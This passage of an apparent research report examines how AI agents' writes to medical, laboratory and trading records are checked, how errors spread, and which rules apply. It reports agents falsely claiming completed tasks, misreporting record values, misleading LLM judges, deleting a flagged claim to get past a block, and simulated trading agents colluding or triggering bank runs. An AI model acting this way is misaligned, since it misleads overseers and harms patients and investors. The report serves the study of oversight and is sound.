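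paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on their correct twins

A judge that flags 85% of the faulty runs and 10% of their twins scores 0.75. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that can't tell the runs apart scores 0.

A judge that sees only the final answer must score about zero at telling a run with an error from a correct run with the same answer, because the two look identical to it. It can still appear to detect such errors if only the faulty runs are counted. Mohammadi's answer-only judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the errors in four such types, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

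Ghafouri varied what the judges could see. The table shows the averages for the six judges when told to check each step.

| What the judge saw | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged by the error | Paired discrimination, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's requests to the record | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
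| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When told more generally to assess the whole run, judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of correct runs and were no better at distinguishing correct runs from faulty ones. They failed even when the error changed the answer, because they couldn't check a reported potassium level against the record. When judges could see everything, their score across all errors was 0.75.

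Showing the judges the agent's reasoning didn't improve the overall result, and it reduced the score for misreported values by 0.18. The judges may have believed the agent's explanation. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a web-task test, describes a GPT-4o judge that accepted failed runs after the agent made misleading statements.

Reading the model's reasoning may not help people much either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen a biased answer did no better after reading the model's reasoning, although the estimate is very imprecise. This is another reason to copy test results onto the approval screen directly from the record.

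### Which errors each method caught

Ghafouri compared the judges with the benchmark's grader and the rule-based checker. The last column counts only runs that a majority of the six judges flagged.

| Error | Faulty runs | Grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
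| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Action contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| False completion | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check, because the order itself was right. It did well on the other errors, but it relies on reference answers, which a hospital wouldn't have for new requests. The checker and the judges don't need reference answers, and together they caught 97% of the errors, because the judges caught wrong codes and units and the checker found most of the contradictions that the judges missed.

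Agents also skipped checks in runs where no one had planted that error. The checker flagged nine of the 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted. In each of the nine, the agent was right to order nothing but had never looked up the result that justified this decision.

The judges did poorly on misreported values partly because they sometimes noticed the error and accepted the run anyway. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 verdicts of "safe", and in nine of them the judge had noted that the reported value contradicted the record.

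Medical training didn't make a judge safer. MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 27B tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught them all. Combining all six judges raised the score only a little, from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors.

The 97% figure warrants some caution. Ghafouri used one simulated record system, mostly short tasks and a single error per run. The server never saved the agents' POST requests, so the judges assessed proposed orders. On a server that saves orders, a reviewer could also look for the stored order, which should expose most false completions. Ghafouri assigned the levels of potential harm by rule, without clinician review, and only 12 errors were in the most serious group.

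The result also lacks a matching false-alarm rate. Ghafouri selected the correct runs because they had passed the rule-based checker, so it couldn't raise a false alarm on any of them. In a hospital, the checker might reject a legitimate order for an unusual patient, and the study can't show how often that would happen.

### Why most alerts would be false

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many alerts when most writes are correct. Suppose a hospital's agents make 10,000 writes and 1% are faulty. Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges in Ghafouri's test, caught 85% of the faulty runs. Its false-alarm rate was about 2.6%, which corresponds to five of the 193 correct runs. At those rates, the hospital would get:

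| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty writes | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Correct writes | 257 | 9,643 | 9,900 |
| All writes | 342 | 9,658 | 10,000 |

Of the 342 alerts, 85 would be real, which matches the 25% that Ghafouri reports. The share of real alerts would rise to 63% if 5% of writes were faulty, and fall to about 3% if 0.1% were. A more accurate agent therefore makes the judge's alerts less reliable, and staff may start to dismiss them.

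The judge can still save a lot of work. If staff read all 10,000 writes and caught a third of the errors, about the best rate in Biro and colleagues' study, they would stop 33 faulty writes. If they read only the 342 alerts and recognised a third of the real errors among them, they would stop 28 while doing about 3% of the reading. They would probably recognise more than a third, because an alert can name the suspected error and a person can spend more time on each case.

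These numbers are rough. The false-alarm rate is based on five cases, so it could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, which would mean 100 to 600 false alerts. The hospital's agents would also make a different mix of errors from the one Ghafouri planted. If they mostly misreported values, the judge would miss far more than 15 errors.

### Checks that run before the write

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) placed the checks between the agent and the record, where they could block a write. Six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, worked with synthetic German radiology documents. The agents recorded who had been told about a finding, prepared cases for a meeting of cancer specialists, and updated the status of follow-up examinations. The researchers tested 48 basic cases. For 43 of these, they also tested a version with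 a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side for a collapsed lung.

With ordinary permissions, 19.4% of runs contained an error that could have had immediate consequences for a patient. Eleven fixed rules reduced this to 16.7%, a difference that could be chance. Adding an LLM judge to the rules reduced it to 13.2%, and the full drop from 19.4% is unlikely to be chance. The choice of agent mattered more than these checks. Without them, the rates ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3.

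These checks stopped a much smaller share of errors than the 97% in Ghafouri's study, probably because many of the errors began in the source documents. A rule can confirm that the transfer letter exists, is current and belongs to the right patient, but the letter may still name the wrong side. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that contained one, and were equally likely to open it whether or not they made a serious error. More than half of their seriously wrong statements in those runs cited it as the source, so they had usually read the false information and relied on it.

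For two of the agents, Eminovic and colleagues replaced the small judge model, Gemma-4-31B, with a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The stronger judge blocked about half as many actions but didn't reduce the errors further.

About two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary, but they didn't noticeably reduce the share of tasks the agents completed correctly, because an agent could revise a blocked write and try again. If a hospital sent each blocked write to a person instead, staff would spend most of their review time on correct entries. In 24% of the runs with a justified block, a serious error remained after revision, for example because the agent deleted the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest.

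Eminovic and colleagues didn't check the scoring of the agents' runs against independent radiologists, and synthetic cases can't show how often such errors occur in a working department. Still, 45% of the serious errors arose when the agent wrote the entry and 55% when it reported the task as complete, so a hospital could ask for human confirmation before an agent closes a task.

### What to give to rules, models and people

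Fixed rules suit precise conditions that software can look up. Software can check that the patient matches the open chart, that the dose is within its limit, that the agent read a recent potassium result before ordering, and that an order the agent reported exists. In a factory, it could block the release of a batch with missing test results. A failed check should block the write, but the organisation needs a way to handle legitimate exceptions and should count how often they occur.

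Language models are more useful as reviewers when the meaning of an entry matters and nobody has written a rule to check it. A model may detect that a code refers to the wrong test, or that a unit makes no sense for the drug. It needs to see the record system's replies as well as the agent's answer, and to catch omissions it should first list what the entry ought to contain. Because the model misses some errors, its verdict of "safe" shouldn't replace approval of a high-stakes write.

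Reviewers are most useful when sources conflict or the record lacks the answer. If a transfer letter says the left lung has collapsed and the hospital's report says the right, a physician can look at the image or examine the patient. The approval screen should show both statements side by side. Eminovic and colleagues also recommend directing human review to the statements that automatic checks can't verify. Reviewers would then have more time for each case than if they had to approve every routine entry.

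A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in drafts that the system will never carry out. If reviewers caught 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 60% and 78%. The planted errors should include missing orders as well as wrong ones, and reviewers should see them during a normal shift, with the usual number of drafts to read.

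## How far does a bad write spread, and can it be undone?

Some wrong entries will get past the software checks and the reviewers. Other people and programs then act on them, so the damage depends largely on how long an entry goes uncorrected and what they do in that time. Staff can usually correct the entry in minutes, but they may not be able to undo a treatment, a delivery or a trade based on it.

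### A wrong laboratory result

Suppose a drug maker tests a batch of 50,000 tablets, which should contain between 95% and 105% of the stated dose. On Monday morning an agent calculates the result from the instrument's reading using an old dilution factor, and enters 98% in the LIMS when the true figure is 89%. An analyst sees that the number is within the limits and releases the result.

At noon a second agent, in the MES, checks whether the batch's tests are complete and within limits. According to the LIMS they are, so the agent marks the batch as released. On Tuesday the warehouse ships 30,000 tablets to a wholesaler, and on Wednesday pharmacies start dispensing them. On Friday an analyst notices the old dilution factor while testing something else.

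The second agent and the warehouse both did their jobs correctly. By Friday the 98% may appear in the MES and on the certificate sent with the shipment, and the batch's status, the stock level and the wholesaler's invoice all depend on it. Correcting the LIMS doesn't necessarily correct the other records. If the MES looks up the result each time, it will get the new figure. If it stored its own copy on Monday, it will keep showing 98% until the LIMS sends a correction that the MES can process. Even then, the batch will stay "released" unless a rule makes the MES reopen the decision.

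To find everything affected, an investigator has to work forwards from the wrong entry. This is much easier with a log that lists which version of each entry an agent read. The investigator searches for every write based on the first version of the result, then for every write based on those, and continues until the search finds nothing new. It will still miss anything that left the systems, such as a printed certificate or a figure that somebody read out over the phone. The investigator also has to find the other results that used the old factor. If the laboratory released 30 of them a day from Monday to Friday, the investigator has 150 results to trace.

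### A diagnosis that other agents copy

Suppose a referral letter mentions that a patient's father had heart failure. An agent drafting the admission note lists heart failure among the patient's own conditions, and a busy physician signs the note. The next day another agent copies the diagnosis from the note into a summary for the ward. A third agent queues fluids at a reduced rate, because too much fluid can be dangerous for someone with heart failure. The discharge letter repeats the diagnosis, and the family doctor's software adds it to the patient's list of conditions.

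A physician who doubts the diagnosis now finds it in four places, along with an order that fits it. They all come from one misread sentence, but the physician could mistake them for strong confirmation. Tests by Sakib and colleagues showed that language models can make the same mistake. An agent's summary should therefore link each diagnosis to the original evidence, such as a heart scan, not to an earlier summary.

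People spread errors this way long before agents did, by copying and pasting. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, analysed 60,127 progress notes from one intensive care unit. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of the notes written by residents, who are physicians in training, rose from 42% to 56%. One reviewer checked the copied text in 173 notes by residents against test results, drug records and signed orders, and found 521 errors, about three per note. Of these notes, 86% had at least one error, and 46% included text copied from another author.

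Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan didn't mention. Another 28% were statements that contradicted the record, and 11% were statements that had once been true but no longer were. One note, for example, reported that a measurement had improved and that the team was stopping a heart drug, but the measurement had since worsened and the team had restarted the drug. Outdated statements were somewhat more common in notes with more copied text.

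Grattan and colleagues checked only copied text, so their study can't show whether typed text contains fewer errors. They also didn't follow individual errors from one note to the next, though clinicians do report that errors spread this way. Those interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* described copying outdated information, forgetting to update it when they were busy, and the risk of pasting text into the wrong patient's chart. In *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, an observational study of surgical teams, there was confusion over a feeding tube even though a resident had already recorded its removal in the note.

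AI may reduce this kind of copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, an emergency-department study, found that notes drafted with AI from the conversation contained less text carried over from earlier notes, but it didn't test whether the notes were accurate. An AI scribe can also draw on what the patient says, whereas an agent that summarises the chart works from whatever is already there. Grattan and colleagues warn that copied errors may contaminate what language models produce. None of these studies traced an agent's own error through later notes and orders, so there is no good estimate of how often such errors spread.

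### Restoring the entry and undoing its effects

An administrator could restore a backup from before the error, but this would also remove every correct entry made since. Staff therefore normally correct only the bad entry and keep the old version on file, so anyone can later see what a physician or plant manager knew at the time. The table shows what this correction fixes and what it doesn't.

| System | Restoring the entry | Undoing what followed |
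|---|---|---|
| LIMS | The laboratory issues a corrected result and informs whoever received the old one | A physician can change the treatment, but can't take back doses already given |
| MES | Quality staff change the batch from "released" to "quarantined" | A recall can bring back unsold tablets, but not those that patients have taken |
| EHR | A clinician amends the diagnosis, or cancels the order | Other practices may keep their copies, and a nurse may already have given the drug |
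| Trading | The broker cancels an order that is still open | A completed trade normally stands, and selling the shares again can mean a loss |

The time in which a simple correction is enough varies widely between systems. A finished batch may sit in the warehouse for days, and quarantining it then prevents all harm to patients. Staff may have minutes or hours to correct a drug order before a nurse acts on it. An order to buy shares at the current price often executes within a fraction of a second. A daily review of agents' writes could therefore work well for batches but be almost useless for trades.

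Exchanges can cancel some completed trades as clearly erroneous, typically when the price was far from the market's. That doesn't help a customer whose agent bought the wrong company's stock at a normal price. If the agent bought 200 shares at $50 and the customer sells them at $49, the customer has the same holdings as before but has lost $200, before fees.

Some corrections also need a second write. If an agent orders potassium for patient 4417 instead of 4471, cancelling the order protects the first patient, but the second goes untreated until somebody places the missing order.

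Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make the strongest claim about irreversible harm. The two Federal Reserve economists divide an agent's expected harm into the probability of a harmful action, its severity and the agent's "blast radius", meaning how much it can reach. They prove that in their model only prevention, not detection or reversal, can make irreversible harm acceptable. The proof assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action, which is true of a trade that executes at once but not of a drug order that waits for a pharmacist. In practice, a review that happens early enough to stop the action counts as prevention.

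### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented case of fast automated writes going wrong involved Knight Capital, a US broker whose software followed fixed rules and used no AI agent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the sequence of events. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order, the "parent", into smaller "child" orders and send them to the market. In late July 2012 it installed new code on the program's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked the work. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was complete, without retesting the function. The new code reused the flag that had once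 switched Power Peg on.

On the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The first went out at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 parent orders and kept sending child orders for each one, because it no longer counted the shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this on to SMARS.

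Senior staff saw large positions building up as the market opened. They tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. In an attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made matters worse because Power Peg then started running on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. Its trades moved prices for other investors, by more than 10% in 37 of the stocks. Knight paid $12 million to settle SEC charges, in the agency's first enforcement action under its market-access rule.

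Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but hadn't linked it to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. The monitoring screen didn't display limits, so whoever watched it had to know them by heart.

A limit on the size of each order would have done little, because the trades averaged about 100 shares and any one of them would have looked normal. Knight also had checks on orders entering SMARS, but not enough on orders leaving it. The equivalent mistake with an agent would be to check the user's request carefully but send the agent's tool calls to the server unchecked.

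A repair to an AI agent could also fail in this way. Staff often respond to a fault by returning to the previous version, which is only safe if they know what that version will do. Before switching an agent back to an older model or set of instructions, an organisation should stop the agent's writes and test the older version.

Knight's software made almost 90,000 trades a minute, while an agent that has to call a language model before each order usually takes seconds per order. An agent may also change its plan when it reads that an order has filled. But an agent can write a program that sends orders without calling the model each time, and a firm can run many agents at once.

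### How much can go out before someone stops it

The amount an agent can write before anybody stops it has a simple upper bound:

exposure ≤ largest write × writes per minute × minutes until stopped

An agent limited to 20 orders a minute, each of up to $500, can place up to $150,000 of orders if it runs for 15 minutes before someone stops it. If the account holds $10,000 in cash and can't borrow, the agent would run out of money after 20 purchases of $500, which takes one minute. But it could sell those shares and reuse the money, so its orders could still total $150,000, though it couldn't lose more than $10,000.

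The bound applies to the value of the orders, which can differ from the money lost. If reselling the shares costs 1% of their value, reversing $150,000 of mistaken purchases would cost $1,500. Short sales and borrowed money can make the loss much larger.

Each of the usual controls reduces a different term:

| Control | What it reduces | Calculation | Orders that can go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the below | | $500 × 20 × 15 | $150,000 |
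| Size cap of $100 | Largest write | $100 × 20 × 15 | $30,000 |
| Rate cap of 2 orders a minute | Writes per minute | $500 × 2 × 15 | $15,000 |
| Delayed commit of 10 minutes | Minutes in which orders take effect | $500 × 20 × 5 | $50,000 |
| Stop switch that works after 2 minutes | Minutes until stopped | $500 × 20 × 2 | $20,000 |

With a delayed commit, the server accepts a write but holds it for a set time before it takes effect. If the delay is 10 minutes and somebody notices the problem after 15, the orders from the last 10 minutes are still waiting. The stop switch has to cancel these too, or they will go out one by one after the agent has stopped. If the delay were longer than the time needed to notice the problem, all of the orders could be cancelled before they went out. Delayed commits suit batch releases, which can often wait a few hours, but not urgent drug orders or trades that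 depend on the current price.

To stop an agent, someone has to notice the problem, decide to stop it and make the stop take effect, and the slowest of these steps limits how fast a stop switch can work. Knight's staff noticed the problem almost at once, and the delay came in the later steps. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An organisation should therefore name people who can stop an agent without waiting to find the cause, and let software stop it automatically if it passes a limit.

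Stopping an agent can also cause problems. An agent that is replacing one drug with another may have cancelled the old order but not yet placed the new one. Whoever stops it needs a list of unfinished tasks.

An organisation can also limit the total directly, for example to $5,000 of orders a day. Knight had this kind of limit but didn't enforce it, and the separate accounts that some brokers offer for agents work similarly. Any cap has to cover all the agents together, because ten agents each allowed 20 orders a minute could send $1.5 million of orders in the same quarter of an hour.

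Outside trading, the bound can be a number of entries instead of a dollar amount. An agent that changes six charts a minute could alter 720 in two hours. But the count doesn't reflect severity, and one tenfold overdose can do more harm than hundreds of misspelt addresses. Rate caps and stop switches protect only the patients after the first, so a write that could kill someone has to be checked before it takes effect.

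### Many agents acting alike

Limits on individual accounts don't prevent many agents from making the same trade at once. Robinhood's customers have about 200,000 accounts for agents. If each account had a $500 order limit and its agent sold $500 of the same stock in the same minute, the sales would total $100 million. That is more than twice the value of the shares that all Robinhood customers trade in an average minute of the regular session.

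Millions of AI agents using the same public data and similar models could reach the same decision together, according to Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*, a Swedish news article. It compares this to the 2007 crash among quantitative funds, whose strategies had seemed independent until they came under pressure. Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025) reports that Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrated risk. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of how markets work, also describes market participants as increasingly correlated.

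A standard formula shows why this matters. Suppose *N* agents estimate the value of a share, each with a typical error of *σ*, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*. The typical error of their average is then

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

If each agent is typically wrong by $10 and the errors are independent, the average error of 1,000 agents is typically about 32 cents. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it is about $5.50, and adding another million agents barely changes that. Nagaraj and Lee prove a related result for extreme losses. When agents share a model, adding more of them cannot reduce these losses below a certain level. Their parameters are illustrative, so the result doesn't show how strongly real agents' errors are correlated.

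Experiments on herding give a more mixed picture, partly because the word has two meanings. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) studies imitation, in which traders ignore their own information and follow the crowd. It repeats an experiment first run by other researchers with 32 finance professionals, in which each trader receives a private signal about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. Four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed their own signal in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models disregarded their signal because of earlier trades in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and when they did, they traded against the trend.

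That is evidence against imitation, at least in older models. When Hansen and Lee gave the agents guidance on maximising profit, they took more account of other traders but still tended not to follow the crowd. Presentation also affected their decisions. When a red signal stood for a high value and a green one for a low value, very few of their decisions were rational.

Agents that never imitate each other can still act alike. The agents in Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, for example, all sold on the same headline. Hansen and Lee explicitly excluded this kind of herding from their study. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Trading* that language models in another simulated market priced an asset close to its true value and showed little tendency to form bubbles, but their strategies varied less than people's.

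Newer experiments are less reassuring about bubbles. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The forecasts themselves set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the dividend, and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the dividends are worth. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a forecast far above the true value nearly comes true, and traders who expect a rise can cause one.

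Five of the 15 models formed bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Three others forecast a price at or very near 60. In the original experiment with people, five of six markets had bubbles. Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Only two of the six had formed bubbles in markets made up of a single model, but bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 runs of the mixed market.

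The more advanced models didn't reliably steady the market. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash forecast a price of about 60 when they traded only with copies of themselves. In a market with five trend-following agents, both began to follow the trend instead. Gemini earned more than GPT-5 Mini by predicting what the other agents would predict, but it made the price swings larger, while GPT-5 Mini made them smaller. Another simulation, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), found that agents' stated expectations translate into trades more directly than people's do, and that changing the agents' prompts can steady the market.

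Agents can also cause a collapse by protecting themselves. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) gave 15 agents deposits in a simulated bank that could survive if enough of them left their money in. Each withdrawal used up cash and could force the bank to sell assets at a discount, which gave the others more reason to withdraw. Nobody told the agents to cause a bank run, but the bank failed in 77% of simulations across seven leading models. In a similar test where lenders decided whether to renew a loan, 83% of simulations ended in failure.

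When depositors could form a coalition that bound its members not to withdraw, the bank failure rate fell to 26%. The commitments worked best when many agents made them early, before withdrawals had weakened the bank. Fu and colleagues chose conditions that made the outcome sensitive to the agents' decisions, and didn't run the same test with people. The failure rates therefore don't show that agents are more likely than human depositors to start a run.

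Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the financial system should limit its dependence on any single model before a problem occurs. That would reduce the damage from one model's error. But using a variety of models isn't enough to keep a market stable. Saxena and colleagues' mixed market formed bubbles, while a market of only Gemini agents did not. All these markets are small simulations, and none shows how agents would behave alongside the human investors and conventional algorithms that still do most of the trading.

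### Algorithms that learn to collude

Trading programs can also harm other investors without placing any order that looks wrong. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that had inside knowledge of an asset's value and learned by trial and error which actions earned most (reinforcement learning). If such traders compete hard, their orders quickly move the price towards the true value and leave little profit. In the simulations, they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing, "without agreement, communication, or intent".

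Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. In some markets, a trading algorithm learns to punish others. It trades cautiously as long as the price suggests that the others are doing the same. If the price suggests they aren't, it trades aggressively for a while. In other markets, the algorithms don't punish each other. They try an aggressive strategy, get a bad result by chance and abandon it too soon, so they all end up trading cautiously.

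Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement. This is a fair criticism of the word "collusion", especially for the second mechanism, and it may matter in court. It doesn't change the economic result, because other investors still face less competition and less accurate prices.

*Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports a similar result for dealers. In a simulation by Cont and Xiong, competing dealers' algorithms learned to keep a wider gap between their buying and selling prices than competition would produce, so customers would pay slightly too much on every trade.

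It is less certain how easily such behaviour would develop outside a simulation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied two firms setting prices for goods. Their algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of simulations they learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. With one price change a day, 50,000 periods would take 137 years. A program that acts every second would complete them in just over two trading days, although a real market might change before the program had learned anything useful.

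Unlike these algorithms, the language-model agents that brokers now let customers use don't normally retrain themselves on the profit from each trade, though they can keep notes on what worked. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which language-model agents colluded in a simulated financial system, so this difference doesn't rule out collusion. Size caps and reviewers wouldn't catch it, because each order is ordinary on its own. An exchange or regulator would have to compare many traders' prices and profits over time.

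## What rules govern agents' writes in laboratories and factories?

A drug maker that lets an agent write to its laboratory or production records must follow rules that predate language models. Under those rules, an agent can enter a test result but not approve one. Other manufacturers have more freedom over what an agent may write, but safety law applies once a write can change what a machine does.

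### Part 11 and electronic records in US drug making

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued Part 11, its rules on electronic records, in 1997. Part 11 covers records that other FDA rules require a company to keep, such as test results and batch records. Open Security Architecture's *FDA 21 CFR Part 11* lists the main controls. A company has to limit access to authorised individuals, check that users have authority for what they do, and train them. It has to keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail, and corrections may not hide earlier entries. It also has to validate the system by showing through documented tests that it works as intended.

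Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), each electronic signature must be "unique to one individual", and nobody else may reuse it. The company must link each signature to its record so that nobody can copy it to another. According to the software vendor eLeaP, the company must verify a person's identity before assigning a signature. The signed record then shows the person's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

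Since 2003, the FDA has enforced some Part 11 requirements flexibly and paid more attention to the records that matter most. Its manufacturing rules still apply in full and include duties that Part 11 doesn't.

### An agent that enters a result

In the earlier example, an agent used an old dilution factor and entered 98% for a batch of tablets instead of 89%. Part 11 doesn't require a person to type the number, and instruments have long sent readings to a LIMS automatically, so an agent may enter such results if the company meets the other conditions.

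Validation is the hardest of these requirements to meet. Vernessa Pollard, a lawyer at DLA Piper, said in BioSpace's *FDA's first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* that the FDA expects companies to validate AI software for each manufacturing use. Testing an agent on tablet results would not validate it for entering injection results. The company would also have to assess every model change, which is difficult with a self-updating model alias like Tulip's.

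The agent also needs its own account, so that the audit trail doesn't attribute its entries to an analyst.

FDA's manufacturing rules also require the person who performed a test to initial or sign the laboratory record, and a second person to sign that they reviewed it for accuracy. Two people should therefore see the 98% before anyone relies on it. They will catch the error only if they check the calculation against the instrument's reading, because the audit trail does not distinguish wrong numbers from right ones.

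### An agent that would approve a result

An agent can't sign as itself, because Part 11 defines an electronic signature as the legal equivalent of an individual's handwritten signature, which an agent doesn't have. It can't use a quality manager's signature either, because only its owner may use it.

The same definition includes a signature that an individual has "authorized", so a company might argue that the manager could authorise the agent in advance to sign whenever a batch's tests are complete and within limits. But the record could then show that she approved a batch while she was asleep and had not seen the results. Her signature would no longer show that anybody had exercised judgment, and FDA's manufacturing rules give the decision to approve or reject a batch to the company's quality unit.

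LabVantage's "electronic signature triggers" are therefore acceptable if they prompt a person to sign, but probably not if they apply the signature themselves. A US drug maker can let an agent gather the evidence for a batch and propose its release, but a person has to approve it.

### FDA's warning letter to Purolea

In April 2026 FDA sent what appears to be its first warning letter on the use of AI in drug manufacturing. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) was addressed to a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the templates for making each batch. An error in a master record can affect every batch made from it.

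The FDA found that Purolea had broken the manufacturing rules by failing to review these documents. The company had also sold drugs without process validation, the tests that show a process reliably makes the right product. When inspectors pointed this out, it replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

Inspectors also saw insects and filth in Purolea's plant, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. James Boiani, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told BioSpace that he considered the case a traditional enforcement action in which AI was heavily involved. The letter doesn't describe an agent writing directly to a production system, and Purolea may only have asked a chatbot for documents and used them.

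The letter requires an authorised person from Purolea's quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent" if the company resumes production. Michael Davis, acting director of FDA's drug centre, later said that this review and clearance had to happen before anyone acted on the output, according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). Taken literally, the requirement allows an agent to prepare drafts for sign-off or make writes that a person approves one by one, but rules out standing permission to write for any task covered by the manufacturing rules.

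A warning letter is addressed to one company and doesn't create a general rule or specify how thorough the review has to be. National Law Review suggests that FDA could accept less review for a tool whose reliability a company has validated, which would reward companies for better tools. Without such a standard, quality staff have good reason to check everything, since FDA may hold them responsible for what they miss, but their signatures don't show how carefully they reviewed each document.

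### Annex 11 in the EU

EU law requires drug makers to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), and inspectors use the European Commission's GMP guidelines to judge whether they do. Annex 11 of these guidelines covers computerised systems. The 2011 version still applies, as the software vendor Scilife points out.

Under that version, someone or validated software must double-check critical data that a person enters by hand. The rule wasn't written with agents in mind, but a cautious company would treat an agent's entries the same way. The guidelines are clearer about release. The system must allow only a Qualified Person, the named expert responsible under EU law, to certify a batch for release. An agent that marked a batch as certified would break this rule even if every test result were correct.

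The European Commission proposed a replacement in July 2025 that has 19 pages instead of five (Maruccia, *EU GMP Annex 11 Ch.4 & Annex 22*). It would tighten the rules on audit trails, electronic signatures, security and supplier oversight, according to the Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. Supplier oversight would matter for agents because the model usually comes from an outside company. The revision isn't final. In the spring, Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations* that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but still had to review them in detail.

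Makers of animal medicines already have firmer rules. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains that a directly binding EU regulation has applied to them since 16 July 2026. The regulation has an annex on computerised systems and data integrity, and uses "shall" where the older guidance used "should".

### Annex 22 and the exclusion of language models

The Commission's July 2025 package also included a new Annex 22 on AI. According to the draft from PIC/S, the inspectors' organisation that helped write it, the annex covers models that are trained on data and have critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Writing a test result or a batch's status would almost certainly qualify.

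The draft allows static models in critical uses if the same input always gives the same output. It excludes generative AI and language models from critical uses but allows them in non-critical work, with qualified people responsible for checking the output. Freezing a language model or setting its temperature to zero would not make it acceptable for critical uses, because the draft explicitly names language models in the exclusion.

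This exclusion has no legal force yet. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* confirmed on 4 November 2026 that the annex was still a consultation draft. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had said in February that it expected a final document by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027.

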